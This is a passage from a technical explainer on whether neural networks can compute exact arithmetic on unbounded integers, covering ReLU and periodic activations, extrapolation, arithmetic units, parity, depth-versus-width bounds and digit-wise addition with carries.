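equals x² at every integer from 0 to 1,000,000. At x = 3, for example, it gives 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9. Multiplication then follows from the identity

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Three sums like S take 2,000,003 units in all. One runs up to 2,000,000 and handles x + y, and the other two handle the possible signs of x − y. The general exact-fit result of 1989 would use one unit for each pair, or about 10¹² units.

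Deeper networks can need far fewer units, because the number of pieces can multiply from layer to layer. Petersen and Zech prove that a ReLU network with one input, L hidden layers and at most w units in each has at most (2w)^L pieces. With three units per layer, 500,001 pieces therefore require at least eight layers. They also describe a network with n layers of three units that exactly squares the fractions 0, 1/2ⁿ, 2/2ⁿ and so on up to 1, by folding the interval from 0 to 1 in half at each layer. If the input is divided by 2ⁿ and the output is multiplied by 4ⁿ, the network exactly squares every integer from 0 to 2ⁿ. With n = 20, it squares integers up to 1,048,576 using 60 hidden units instead of 500,001. However, multiplying the output by 4²⁰, about 10¹², magnifies any inaccuracy inside the network.

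Ten more layers extend the range by a factor of 1,024. No fixed number of layers covers all integers, because the number of pieces stays finite.

### Units that square their input

The obstacle disappears if the activation is σ(z) = z². Two hidden units, one receiving x + y and the other x − y, then multiply any two real numbers exactly through the identity above, with output weights 1/4 and −1/4. For 427 and 38, they compute 465² = 216,225 and 389² = 151,321, and a quarter of the difference is 16,226. Squaring units can also add, because any sum z equals ((z + 1)² − (z − 1)²)/4.

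Squaring units are not universal, because one hidden layer of them produces only polynomials of degree at most 2. Two ReLU units compute |x| exactly, but the best approximation that squaring units can give between −1 and 1 is x² + 1/8, which is off by 1/8 at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1.

Universality on compact sets and exactness on unbounded ones are therefore independent properties, but one activation can have both. The squared ReLU, max(z, 0)², is not a polynomial, so networks that use it are universal by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues. These networks can also square a number exactly, since max(z, 0)² + max(−z, 0)² = z², and can therefore multiply two numbers exactly with four units.

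| Units in one hidden layer | Universal on compact sets | Exact x + y on the whole plane | Exact xy on the whole plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | yes | no | no |
| ReLU | yes | yes | no |
| Squaring, z² | no | yes | yes |
| Squared ReLU, max(z, 0)² | yes | yes | yes |

### Discounting the error on large inputs

Another way to bring unbounded inputs under a theorem is to change the measure of closeness. *The Universal Approximation Property* (2019) calls uniform approximation on compact sets "a very local form of approximation" and modifies the network type so that its functions can match different growth rates. A weighted error instead leaves the network alone and divides the error at each input u by a quantity that grows with the input's distance ‖u‖ from the origin:

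$$\sup_{u}\frac{|f(u)-F(u)|}{(1+\|u\|)^{\gamma}}.$$

A larger exponent γ > 0 gives large inputs less weight in the measure. Neufeld and Schmocker (2024) prove in *Universal Approximation Results for Neural Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Function* that networks with one hidden layer can make this error as small as we like on the whole space. The target f must be continuous, and f(u)/(1 + ‖u‖)^γ must tend to 0 as ‖u‖ grows. The activation must be non-polynomial and meet the same growth condition, which for ReLU means γ > 1. *Global universal approximation of functional input maps on weighted spaces* (2023) had already used such weights for inputs that are functions or paths.

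On the diagonal, xy equals ‖u‖²/2, so the theorem covers multiplication only for γ > 2. With γ = 2.5 and a weighted error of 10⁻⁶, the network may be off by about 75 at x = y = 1,000, and by about 2.4 billion at x = y = 1,000,000, where the product is a trillion. Beyond about x = y = 2 × 10¹¹, the permitted error exceeds the product, so a network that outputs 0 there would still satisfy the error bound.

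This tolerance is also why the theorem holds. Far enough from the origin, any target and any network that meet the growth condition count as close to each other, so the network only has to approximate the target on a bounded region. Rounding gives the correct integer only if the actual error is below 1/2, and with these numbers the theorem guarantees this only within about 189 of the origin. A smaller weighted error enlarges this region, but it stays finite.

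### Trained networks beyond their training range

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces this line of work to experiments in 1992, in which feedforward networks failed to extrapolate simple polynomials. Every finite ReLU network must eventually become linear, and although this could happen far beyond the training data, Xu and colleagues found that it happens almost immediately outside the training range. They fitted straight lines to trained networks' outputs there, along directions from the origin, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in very small steps, they proved that the slope approaches a constant and that the deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots.

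The results for linear targets were much better. In the same idealized setting, Xu and colleagues proved that d inputs at right angles to each other, together with their negatives, are enough to learn a linear function of d variables everywhere. For addition, the four pairs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough. A more practical version of the theorem requires training data that covers every direction from the origin, which data with only positive numbers does not. In the experiments, errors were much larger when some directions were missing.

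Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that extrapolation in this setting can be quadratic instead of linear near the origin, but this exception does not help with large integers.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on x² with three activations, training networks with 64 hidden units on inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line, and the sigmoid network leveled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. The sigmoid network's error on x² grows without limit because its output is bounded, although the paper describes the error itself as bounded. A ReLU network trained on |x|, which ReLU networks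 can represent exactly, extrapolated with essentially no error.

Within the training range, a ReLU network with twelve hidden units had an error of 0.399 on x² after training on 5 points and 0.052 after training on 150. It used ten bends in one case and twelve in the other, so most of the gain came from placing the bends better. Rocha and colleagues stress that such a network is still wrong almost everywhere between the few points where it meets the curve. This matters less for integers than they suggest, because there are no inputs between consecutive integers, and S(x) above gives every square up to a trillion exactly.

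Building squares into a network can help with quadratic targets, but it does not always. Xu and colleagues found that networks with quadratic activations extrapolated quadratic functions well with two layers but not with four, because stacked squares produce higher powers that the training data does not rule out. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), four-layer networks with half of their ReLUs replaced by quadratic and identity units did better than ReLU networks on polynomials of degree 2 and 3. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply their internal values together, reports a proof that such networks can extrapolate to some nonlinear functions.

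An activation function that does not suit the target only changes the kind of error. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) compared several neural networks with ordinary polynomial fitting on two physics problems. Networks with sine activations oscillated outside the range of the data instead of continuing in a straight line. The relative error of every neural network was 2 to 20 times that of the polynomial fit.

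### Arithmetic units

A more direct remedy is to give the network components that add and multiply. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, proposed a unit with an adding part, a multiplying part and a learned gate that chooses between them. The adding part takes a weighted sum and pushes its weights toward −1, 0 or 1. The multiplying part adds logarithms and then takes the exponential:

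$$\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\log(|z_i|+\epsilon)\Big).$$

With weights of 1, this gives (|x| + ε)(|y| + ε), where ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of 0. The result differs slightly from |xy| and is always positive, even when xy is negative. A weight of −1 gives division, but the output becomes very large when the divisor is near 0.

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, gave up division and multiplied the factors wᵢzᵢ + 1 − wᵢ directly instead of using logarithms, where each weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes zᵢ in the product, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1, which leaves the product unchanged. They also made addition and multiplication separate units, because the learned gate chose between them almost at random.

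In the main test, a network received 100 numbers and had to add up two stretches of the list, then combine the two sums with one arithmetic operation. The numbers were between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in the test. Each percentage below is the share of 100 training runs that succeeded.

| Network | Multiplication | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trask and colleagues, with gate | 0% | 14% | 14% |
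| Trask and colleagues, without gate | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Madsen and Johansen | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary linear layers | not tested | 100% | 7% |

Linear layers can represent subtraction exactly, so their 7% is a failure of training.

A network counts as successful here if its error is no larger than that of a nearly perfect network whose weights are off by 0.00001. Even that nearly perfect network is not exact on large integers. If both weights in a two-input multiplication unit are 0.99999 instead of 1, its output for n × n is too small by about 0.00002 × n(n − 1). This error reaches 1/2 at n = 159, so rounding the output gives the wrong answer for 159 × 159 and every larger square. Multiplying integers of every size correctly requires weights of exactly 1. Rounding each trained weight to the nearest whole number would produce these weights if training had found the right pattern.

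Finding the pattern remains the hard part. *Neural Power Units* (2020) judged that no unit available at the time completely solved simple arithmetic. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) reports success in all 900 runs across the four basic operations and nine ranges of numbers. In those runs, however, Curry had already fixed the weights that combine the two inputs, so training only had to choose between ordinary sums and sums of logarithms. When training also had to find those weights, it succeeded much less often.

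Similar components can help inside a language model. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) added learned arithmetic operators to one and tested it on addition and subtraction problems with 14 to 20 digits, longer than any numbers in training. Accuracy rose from 1.3% to 39.7%, still far from exact arithmetic. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained networks to multiply using digits as inputs instead of magnitudes. The networks learn a procedure that works through the digits, and a proof shows that the procedure extracted from the trained network is exact.

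## Telling odd from even for every whole number

ReLU networks cannot approximate multiplication over all whole numbers because products grow faster than any linear function. The odd-even function, by contrast, is bounded. It equals 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, so a network that always outputs 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. No ReLU or sigmoid network of any size has a smaller uniform error over all whole numbers, because the function alternates forever and the output of any such network eventually stops switching between rising and falling.

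Beyond its last bend, a ReLU network equals ax + b. For an odd integer n in that region and its two even neighbors, the targets at n − 1, n and n + 1 are 0, 1 and 0. These targets have a second difference of −2, but a straight line has a second difference of 0, so, as with the squares, the network is off by at least 1/2 at one or more of the three integers. If a is not 0, the error grows without limit as x increases.

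Reading every output above 1/2 as "odd" and every other output as "even" does not help. A straight line crosses 1/2 at most once, so all large enough integers get the same label, and half of these labels are wrong. A sigmoid network also fails, because its output tends to some limit L as x grows. Its error approaches |L| on the even numbers and |1 − L| on the odd ones, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more, as with a single jump.

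### What networks can approximate on the whole line

Teun van Nuland's *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* examines which functions networks can approximate uniformly, meaning with one error bound for all inputs, however large. The first theorem covers continuous activations that approach a straight line at each end but are not straight lines themselves, such as ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid. With any of these activations, one hidden layer can uniformly approximate every continuous function that vanishes at infinity, meaning its values tend to 0 far from the origin in every direction.

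With ReLU and a single input, the proof takes only a few lines. The combination

$$B(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and is 0 everywhere else. It is itself a second difference, which is why the straight lines cancel on the right. A function that vanishes at infinity stays below ε in size outside some bounded interval. Narrow, shifted copies of B add up to a zigzag that follows the function inside the interval and equals 0 far outside it. For example, 500,000 copies of B answer the question "is x odd and below a million?" exactly for every whole number.

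With two inputs, the bump becomes a ridge, because a unit responds only to a weighted sum of its inputs. A ridge runs to infinity at constant height, and van Nuland proves that no network with one hidden layer vanishes at infinity unless it is 0 everywhere. Such networks can still approximate functions that vanish at infinity as closely as desired. The proof adds together N ridges that pass through the origin in evenly spaced directions, each with a height proportional to 1/N. All of them overlap at the origin, where they form a peak, but far enough away at most two overlap, so the total there is of order 1/N. An indirect argument then extends the result from these peaks to all functions that vanish at infinity.

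Van Nuland determines the full class of functions that networks can approximate when the activation is bounded and has a finite limit at each end. With one input and a sigmoid activation, this class is the continuous functions that have a finite limit at each end, and extra hidden layers do not enlarge it. If the activation has the same limit at both ends, the function must too. The condition on limits comes from compactness. Adding the endpoints −∞ and +∞ makes the line compact, like a closed interval, and a function extends continuously to these endpoints exactly when it has limits there.

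With several inputs, a second hidden layer can let a network approximate more functions. Two layers of sigmoids can approximate anything that sums of products of sigmoids can, and a third layer adds nothing. One layer cannot closely approximate h(x)h(y) over the whole plane, where h is a ramp from 0 to 1 and the product is a smoothed version of "and". Adding a one-layer network's limits at infinity in two opposite directions gives the same total, c, for almost every direction, because each sigmoid unit contributes a fixed amount. For h(x)h(y), the total is 1 if x and y have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs. Since c differs from one of these values by at least 1/2, the network is off by at least 1/4 somewhere. If the activation has equal limits at plus and minus infinity, one hidden layer can approximate everything that more layers can.

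The functions sin x and e^x both lie outside the class. Because sin x keeps returning to −1 and 1, every sigmoid network has an error of at least 1 on it, and the error on e^x is unlimited. ReLU networks cannot approximate either function to every tolerance, because any function they can approximate that well must approach a straight line as x grows large in either direction. The odd-even function is outside the class for the same reason as sin x. Van Nuland notes one exception for activations specially tailored to such functions.

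### An activation that repeats

The cosine is such an activation. The function

$$p(x)=\frac{1-\cos(\pi x)}{2}$$

is exactly 0 at every even integer and exactly 1 at every odd one. It takes two cosine units, one for cos(πx) and one with input weight 0 for the constant. Its slope never exceeds π/2 and is 0 at the integers, so an input error of 0.1 changes the output by only about 0.024.

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved a more general result, which they call a universal extrapolation theorem. Their activation, Snake, is x + sin²x in its simplest form. One hidden layer of Snake units can uniformly approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function on the whole line. The approximation holds on an infinite domain because, once the network has the right period, its error over one period repeats in all the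 others. Two Snake units are enough for the odd-even function. With inputs πx/2 and −πx/2, their linear parts cancel, and half their sum is sin²(πx/2), which equals p(x).

The weight π must be exact, however. If it is off by one part in a million, the wave drifts out of step with the integers. Near x = 500,000 the output is about 1/2 for odd and even numbers alike, and for the next million integers the labels are swapped. An activation that repeats after exactly 2, such as an endless zigzag between 0 and 1, would need only a weight of 1, but that activation already computes the odd-even function on the integers. Scaling the inputs to t = x/N does not avoid the problem, because the weight becomes πN and the steepest slope πN/2.

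Waves also give remainders on division by other numbers. For division by 3, the remainder of every integer x is

$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sin\frac{2\pi x}{3}-\cos\frac{2\pi x}{3}.$$

At x = 5, the sine is −√3/2 and the cosine is −1/2, so the formula gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. In *Classification of integers based on residue classes via modern deep learning algorithms* (2023), Wu, Yang and colleagues recovered these coefficients by linear regression on 150 integers below 2³². After rounding, the fitted formula was right on all 50 test numbers, and a similar formula with three sine-cosine pairs worked for division by 7. Wu and colleagues had supplied the wavelengths, so the regression fitted only the coefficients.

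### Folding the range in half

ReLU networks can also tell odd from even up to a limit, and depth makes this cheap. The tent map T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLU units compute it:

$$T(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)\big).$$

To classify an integer n between 0 and 2^m, divide it by 2^m and apply T m times. For m = 3, this gives:

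| n | n/8 | After one fold | After two folds | After three folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Each fold halves a range from 0 to 2^k, starting with k = m. It leaves numbers in the lower half unchanged and replaces each number n in the upper half with 2^k − n. Since 2^k is even, n and 2^k − n are both odd or both even, so the fold doesn't change the answer. After m folds, only 0 and 1 remain.

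With m = 20, the network uses 60 units and gives the right answer for every integer up to 1,048,576. It outputs 0 for anything larger, so it is wrong on every odd number above that limit. Each doubling of the range takes one more fold. The same three units can do all the folding if the network feeds its output back into itself, but the number of repetitions still has to grow with the range.

Scaling the input also makes the composed function very steep. Its slope doubles with each fold, reaching 2^m, or 1,048,576 for m = 20. With magnitude inputs, the first fold can be ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 2^(m−1)), and each later fold halves the bias. For n = 5 and m = 3, the three folds give 3, 1 and 1. Every fold has slopes of only 1 and −1, so the composed function does too, but the biases are large, up to 524,288 for m = 20.

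### Depth against width

A network with one hidden layer needs far more units for the same task. Its output must cross 1/2 between every two neighboring integers, so it crosses at least 2^m times from 0 to 2^m. Each straight piece of the output crosses at most once, so the output must have at least 2^m − 1 bends. Each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the network needs at least 2^m − 1 units, which is 1,048,575 for m = 20.

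*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) generalized this count to networks with any number of layers. Its test problem has 2^k evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 with alternating labels, which makes it the odd-even function on scaled inputs. Adding two piecewise linear functions gives at most the total of their pieces, while composing them can multiply the numbers of pieces. This leads to the earlier limit of (2w)^l pieces for l layers of at most w units. A network with too few pieces has too few crossings to match the alternating labels. If w is at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1), the network mislabels at least one sixth of the points. For k = 103, which covers all integers of up to 31 digits, ten layers of 512 units still mislabel at least one sixth, while 206 layers of at most two units can label every point correctly.

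This bound applies to the share of wrong answers, so the failure shows up in the average error, unlike the failure at a single jump. The average-error theorems still hold because they set no limit on the network's size.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to many other kinds of units, including those that take a maximum. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2^k ReLU units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. With k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units in 2,008 layers, and the shallow ones have up to 1,024 units in at most ten layers. Depth can also help with functions that do not oscillate so rapidly along a line. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe functions of many inputs that need exponentially many units with one hidden layer but only moderately many with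 two.

The advantage of depth depends on how one measures a network's size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that this advantage disappears for repeated tents if one measures the size of the weights instead of the number of units. Suppose each tent has height a, with a at most 1/2, instead of height 1. Composing L of them gives a(2a)^(L−1) T(x), a single low tent with no new oscillations. With a = 1/6, three compositions leave a tent of height 1/54. For scaled inputs, the folds work only because each one stretches the range back to full height, which also makes the function steep.

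### What training finds

Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on several functions, including sin x, using inputs between −5 and 5 but leaving out those between −1 and 1. Outside the training range, ReLU and tanh networks (tanh is a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1) failed on the sine wave, just as ReLU and sigmoid networks fail on x². Snake networks continued the sine wave at the right frequency but at slightly the wrong height.

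A pure sine activation can represent the same wave but is harder to train. Shifting a unit's input by 2π doesn't change its output, so there are infinitely many equivalent solutions with barriers between them, and the gradient gives only local information. Ziyin and colleagues argue that Snake trains more easily because it never decreases. On a standard image classification task, Snake did about as well as ReLU.

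Better results with sine units do not always come from their periodicity. In one experiment in *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025), networks with tanh or a truncated sine did as well as those with a full sine. After the usual normalization, most of the units' inputs lay between −1.5 and 1.5, where a sine does not repeat and looks much like a tanh.

Periodicity did matter in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025), where the task is to add m numbers between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder of the sum on division by p. The network receives only how often each number occurs. Two sine units with biases are enough for lists of every length. The first layer computes the sum s, and the two units give the sine and cosine of 2πs/p. The output layer can combine these to give each possible remainder r the score cos(2π(s − r)/p), which is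 highest for the correct remainder.

Huang and Li prove that ReLU networks without biases need at least (m − p)/(p + 2) hidden units for lists of length m. Finding the last digit of a sum of 811 decimal digits therefore takes at least 67 units. Such a network also cannot be exact for two lengths that leave different remainders when divided by p. If the list contains only ones, making it longer multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the same remainder still scores highest even though the correct remainder has changed. This second result depends on the missing biases, but ReLU networks cannot be exact on all integers even with biases.

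Huang and Li trained sine and ReLU networks on lists of 2 to 19 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks stayed almost perfect far beyond the training lengths. The ReLU networks had trouble even at the training lengths and did no better than chance on longer lists. Adding biases to the sine networks made them succeed more reliably.

Sine units also carry a risk because they are so flexible on unbounded integers. Huang and Li recall a classical result that, for any k, there are k whole numbers x at which the signs of sin(ax) can form any of the 2^k possible patterns, depending on the choice of a. Many frequencies can therefore fit the same training data but give different answers on other numbers. For bounded lists and a fixed number of sine units, Huang and Li prove that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to p.

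A network with ordinary units that takes an integer's magnitude as input may be unable to tell odd from even, however it is trained. Wu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with layers of 64 and 32 units on this task for integers below 2³², and its accuracy was about 0.5. They explain such results by saying that a perfect fit is possible in theory but impractical to find. For a network of this size, however, the counting argument shows that no perfect fit exists. The network's output has at most 128 × 64 = 8,192 linear pieces, so its label can change at most 16,383 times over more than four billion integers. No choice of weights could raise its accuracy over the whole range above 0.500002.

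Encoding the input differently can help a network when changing its weights cannot. Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, trained an ordinary network with five layers of 512 units on waves between 0 and 0.7 and tested it between 0.7 and 1. When the input was a single number, the network could not even fit the training data, and its error was about the same as if it had always predicted the mean. When the inputs were the number's first 16 binary digits, the test error on a sine wave with 24 cycles between 0 and 1 was 0.6% of the error from always predicting the mean.

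That case is easy because, with an even number of cycles, the second half of the range repeats the first, so a network can ignore the first bit and still give the right answer. But the error was only 1.8% with about 22.6 cycles, where this shortcut fails, and Powell and colleagues do not know why. With 17 cycles, the error rose to 29%. The method also does not work beyond the scaled range, and the training inputs have to include values above 0.5 so that the first bit is sometimes 1.

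Telling odd from even is trivial with binary digits because the last bit is the answer, and Wu and colleagues' small network reached an accuracy of 1.000 with them. With decimal digits it reached 0.864, although only the last digit matters. Finding the remainder after division by 3 is harder because the remainder depends on every decimal digit. BERT, an early transformer from Google, told odd from even perfectly using decimal digits, but its accuracy on remainders after division by 3 stayed at chance until Wu and colleagues added the sum of the digits to the input.

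## Adding numbers written as digits

Digit inputs make it trivial to tell odd from even, but they make addition harder. Two ReLU units can add any two real numbers given as magnitudes. With digits, the network must also work out the carries, and the argument that addition is discontinuous is based on them.

### The carry rule

Number the columns from the right, starting with 0, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i. The column sum sᵢ also includes the carry cᵢ₋₁ from the column to its right, which is 0 for the units column. The new carry cᵢ and the answer's digit oᵢ follow from it:

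$$s_i=a_i+b_i+c_{i-1},\qquad c_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s_i\ge 10\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad o_i=s_i-10\,c_i.$$

If sᵢ could be any real number, both outputs would jump at sᵢ = 10, the carry from 0 to 1 and the digit from nearly 10 to 0. Yuan and colleagues count one surface of such jumps for each column, so the number of surfaces grows linearly with the number of digits. Changing one carry can also change every digit to its left, as when 9999 + 0 becomes 9999 + 1.

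But sᵢ is always a whole number from 0 to 19, so it never falls between 9 and 10. The ramp built earlier for a single carry therefore gives the exact value in every column:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-9)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-10),\qquad o=s-10\,c.$$

For 9999 + 1, the columns work out as follows:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | s | ReLU(s − 9) | ReLU(s − 10) | Carry out | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
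| 0 | 9, 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9, 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9, 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9, 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reading the last column from the bottom up gives 10000. For 9999 + 0, s is 9 in each of the first four columns, every carry is 0, and the answer is 9999.

### One layer for each column

A network can add two n-digit numbers using one layer per column. The layer for column i needs three units for sᵢ, ReLU(sᵢ − 9) and ReLU(sᵢ − 10), plus one unit for each other column to pass on either a finished digit or a pair of digits whose incoming carry has not been computed. The network therefore has n layers of n + 2 units each, and the last carry is the leading digit of the answer. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes 120 units, compared with 10²⁰ for the general exact-fit result.

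*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) gives a similar construction for binary numbers. Each round replaces the two numbers a and b with two others with the same total. The first is the sum without carries, which has a 1 wherever exactly one of a and b does. The second contains the carries, moved one place to the left. For a pair of bits with sum s, the bit without the carry is ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) and the carry is ReLU(s − 1), so a single layer performs the round.

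For 0001 + 0111, or 1 + 7, the successive pairs of partial sum and shifted carry are 0110 and 0010, then 0100 and 0100, then 0000 and 1000, and finally 1000 and 0000. The answer is 1000, or 8. Each round moves the carry one place, so numbers with B bits may need B rounds.

This gives a network of width 2B and depth B, but it drops any carry out of the last column, so its answer can be off by a multiple of 2^B. Kratsios and colleagues add room for the extra bits to get the exact sum of two integers with B bits and a sign. Their network has width at most 2B + 4 and depth B + 2, or at most 132 units in each of 66 layers when B = 64.

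Multiplication takes more units because it adds up one shifted copy of the first number for each 1 in the second. Kratsios and colleagues bound both the width and the depth by roughly B², or about 4,100 each for 64 bits, and this network keeps only the lowest B bits of the product. (Their lemma gives the width as B² + 1, but its own recursion adds up to B² + B.)

Kratsios and colleagues also prove that a network can exactly fit any function between numbers stored with a fixed number of bits, but they call the size required for the worst functions "wildly infeasible". The adder is small because addition has a short procedure, which the network copies step by step, though each new value of B still requires a new network.

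### Errors along a chain of nines

These networks are exact only if nothing disturbs their values. Yuan and colleagues bound the error after k steps by L^k ε, where ε is the error of one step and L is the step's Lipschitz constant. A long row of nines is the natural test of this bound because each carry depends on the one before.

In a column whose two digits add up to 9, an incoming carry c makes s = 9 + c. The ramp from 9 to 10 then returns ReLU(c) − ReLU(c − 1), which equals c for any c between 0 and 1. A carry of 0.95 therefore remains 0.95 after any number of such columns. L is 1 for this ramp, and the error stays the same.

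The digits are more sensitive than the carries, because o = 9 + c − 10c = 9(1 − c), which multiplies any error in c by nine. If the 1 in 9999 + 1 reaches the network as 0.95, the four right-hand digits come out as 0.45 and the leading digit as 0.95, so rounding still gives 10000. If the 1 reaches it as 0.94, the four digits come out as 0.54, and the rounded answer is 11111.

New errors also add up along the chain. If every column sum is too low by ε, then after k columns the carry is too low by kε and the digit is off by 9kε. With ε = 0.001, the 56th digit is the first to round incorrectly. The error grows linearly rather than exponentially, but it still limits how long the chain can be.

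A steeper ramp removes the limit:

$$R(s)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-9.25)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-9.75).$$

The carry function equals 0 up to 9.25 and 1 from 9.75 upward, so any column sum within 0.25 of the correct whole number gives an exact carry. An error this small therefore doesn't reach the next column. It affects only the digit in its own column, where rounding removes it.

| Ramp | L | L^k ε for k = 100, ε = 0.001 | Carry error after 100 nines, each sum 0.001 too low | Digit error there |
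|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 9 to 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| From 9.25 to 9.75 | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0 | 0.001 |

The steeper ramp has a much worse bound but a smaller error. The bound uses the steepest slope at every step, and that slope occurs only between 9.25 and 9.75. The difference between two sums on either side of 9.5 doubles in each column of nines, so the whole network has a slope of 2^k there. But whole-number digits with errors below 0.25 never produce sums that close to 9.5. Yuan and colleagues also say that the Lipschitz constant has to grow at each step to keep the boundaries precise, whereas here the slope of every step stays at 2.

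Bournez and colleagues repeatedly apply the same ramp, with its ends at 1/4 and 3/4, to values near 0 and 1. Each application doubles a value's distance from 1/2 until the value reaches 0 or 1. After ten applications, every number at least 1/2,048 away from 1/2 has become exactly 0 or 1.

The binary adder of Kratsios and colleagues has no flat regions of this kind. If two bits that should both be 1 are each too small by η, their sum without carries is 2η instead of 0. Putting the ramp of Bournez and colleagues between rounds would remove such errors if they stay below 1/4.

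### Carries in a fixed number of layers

Both adders need more layers for longer numbers, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Circuit theory shows, however, that constant depth is enough for addition. Yuan and colleagues wrongly conclude from the theory that transformers of constant depth "cannot, for instance, compute multi-digit addition" unless they write intermediate steps.

A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines two circuit classes, AC⁰ and TC⁰. Both allow a different circuit for each input length n, but the depth must stay constant as n grows, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially in n. AC⁰ allows NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their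 inputs are 1.

Addition belongs to AC⁰ because a circuit can find all the carries at once. Let tᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i, without any incoming carry. If tᵢ is 10 or more, column i creates a carry whatever happens to its right. If tᵢ is 9, it passes on any carry it receives, and if tᵢ is 8 or less, it stops any carry. So there is a carry out of column i exactly when the first sum other than 9, starting at column i and moving right, is at least 10.

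Engineers call this method carry look-ahead, and say that a column "generates" or "propagates" a carry. In the University of Maryland's *Fast Addition*, propagating is like standing in a line and handing on a sheet of paper that someone else brought. Kelliher (2002), in *Carry Lookahead Addition*, writes out the formulas for binary numbers. The carry into column 2 is

$$c_2=g_1+p_1g_0+p_1p_0c_0,$$

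where gᵢ means that column i generates a carry, pᵢ means that it propagates one, and c₀ is the carry into column 0. The plus signs stand for OR and the products for AND. Longer numbers need more and longer products, but the depth stays the same.

Computer processors don't reach constant depth, because a physical gate accepts only a few inputs. With two-input gates, the delay grows with the logarithm of n, according to course notes from the University of Maryland. Designers often join four 4-bit look-ahead units into a 16-bit adder whose gates have at most four inputs. A hidden unit in a neural network, however, can add up any number of inputs.

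With ReLU units, two hidden layers are therefore enough for any fixed number of digits. The first layer has four units for each column, which compute tᵢ and the three values ReLU(tᵢ − 8), ReLU(tᵢ − 9) and ReLU(tᵢ − 10). Weighted sums of them show whether the column generates or propagates a carry:

$$g_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i-9)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i-10),$$
$$p_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i-8)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i-9)+\mathrm{ReLU}(t_i-10).$$

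Here gᵢ is 1 when tᵢ is at least 10, and pᵢ is 1 only when tᵢ is exactly 9. The second layer then gives the carry out of column i:

$$c_i=\sum_{j=0}^{i}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_j+p_{j+1}+\dots+p_i-(i-j)\big).$$

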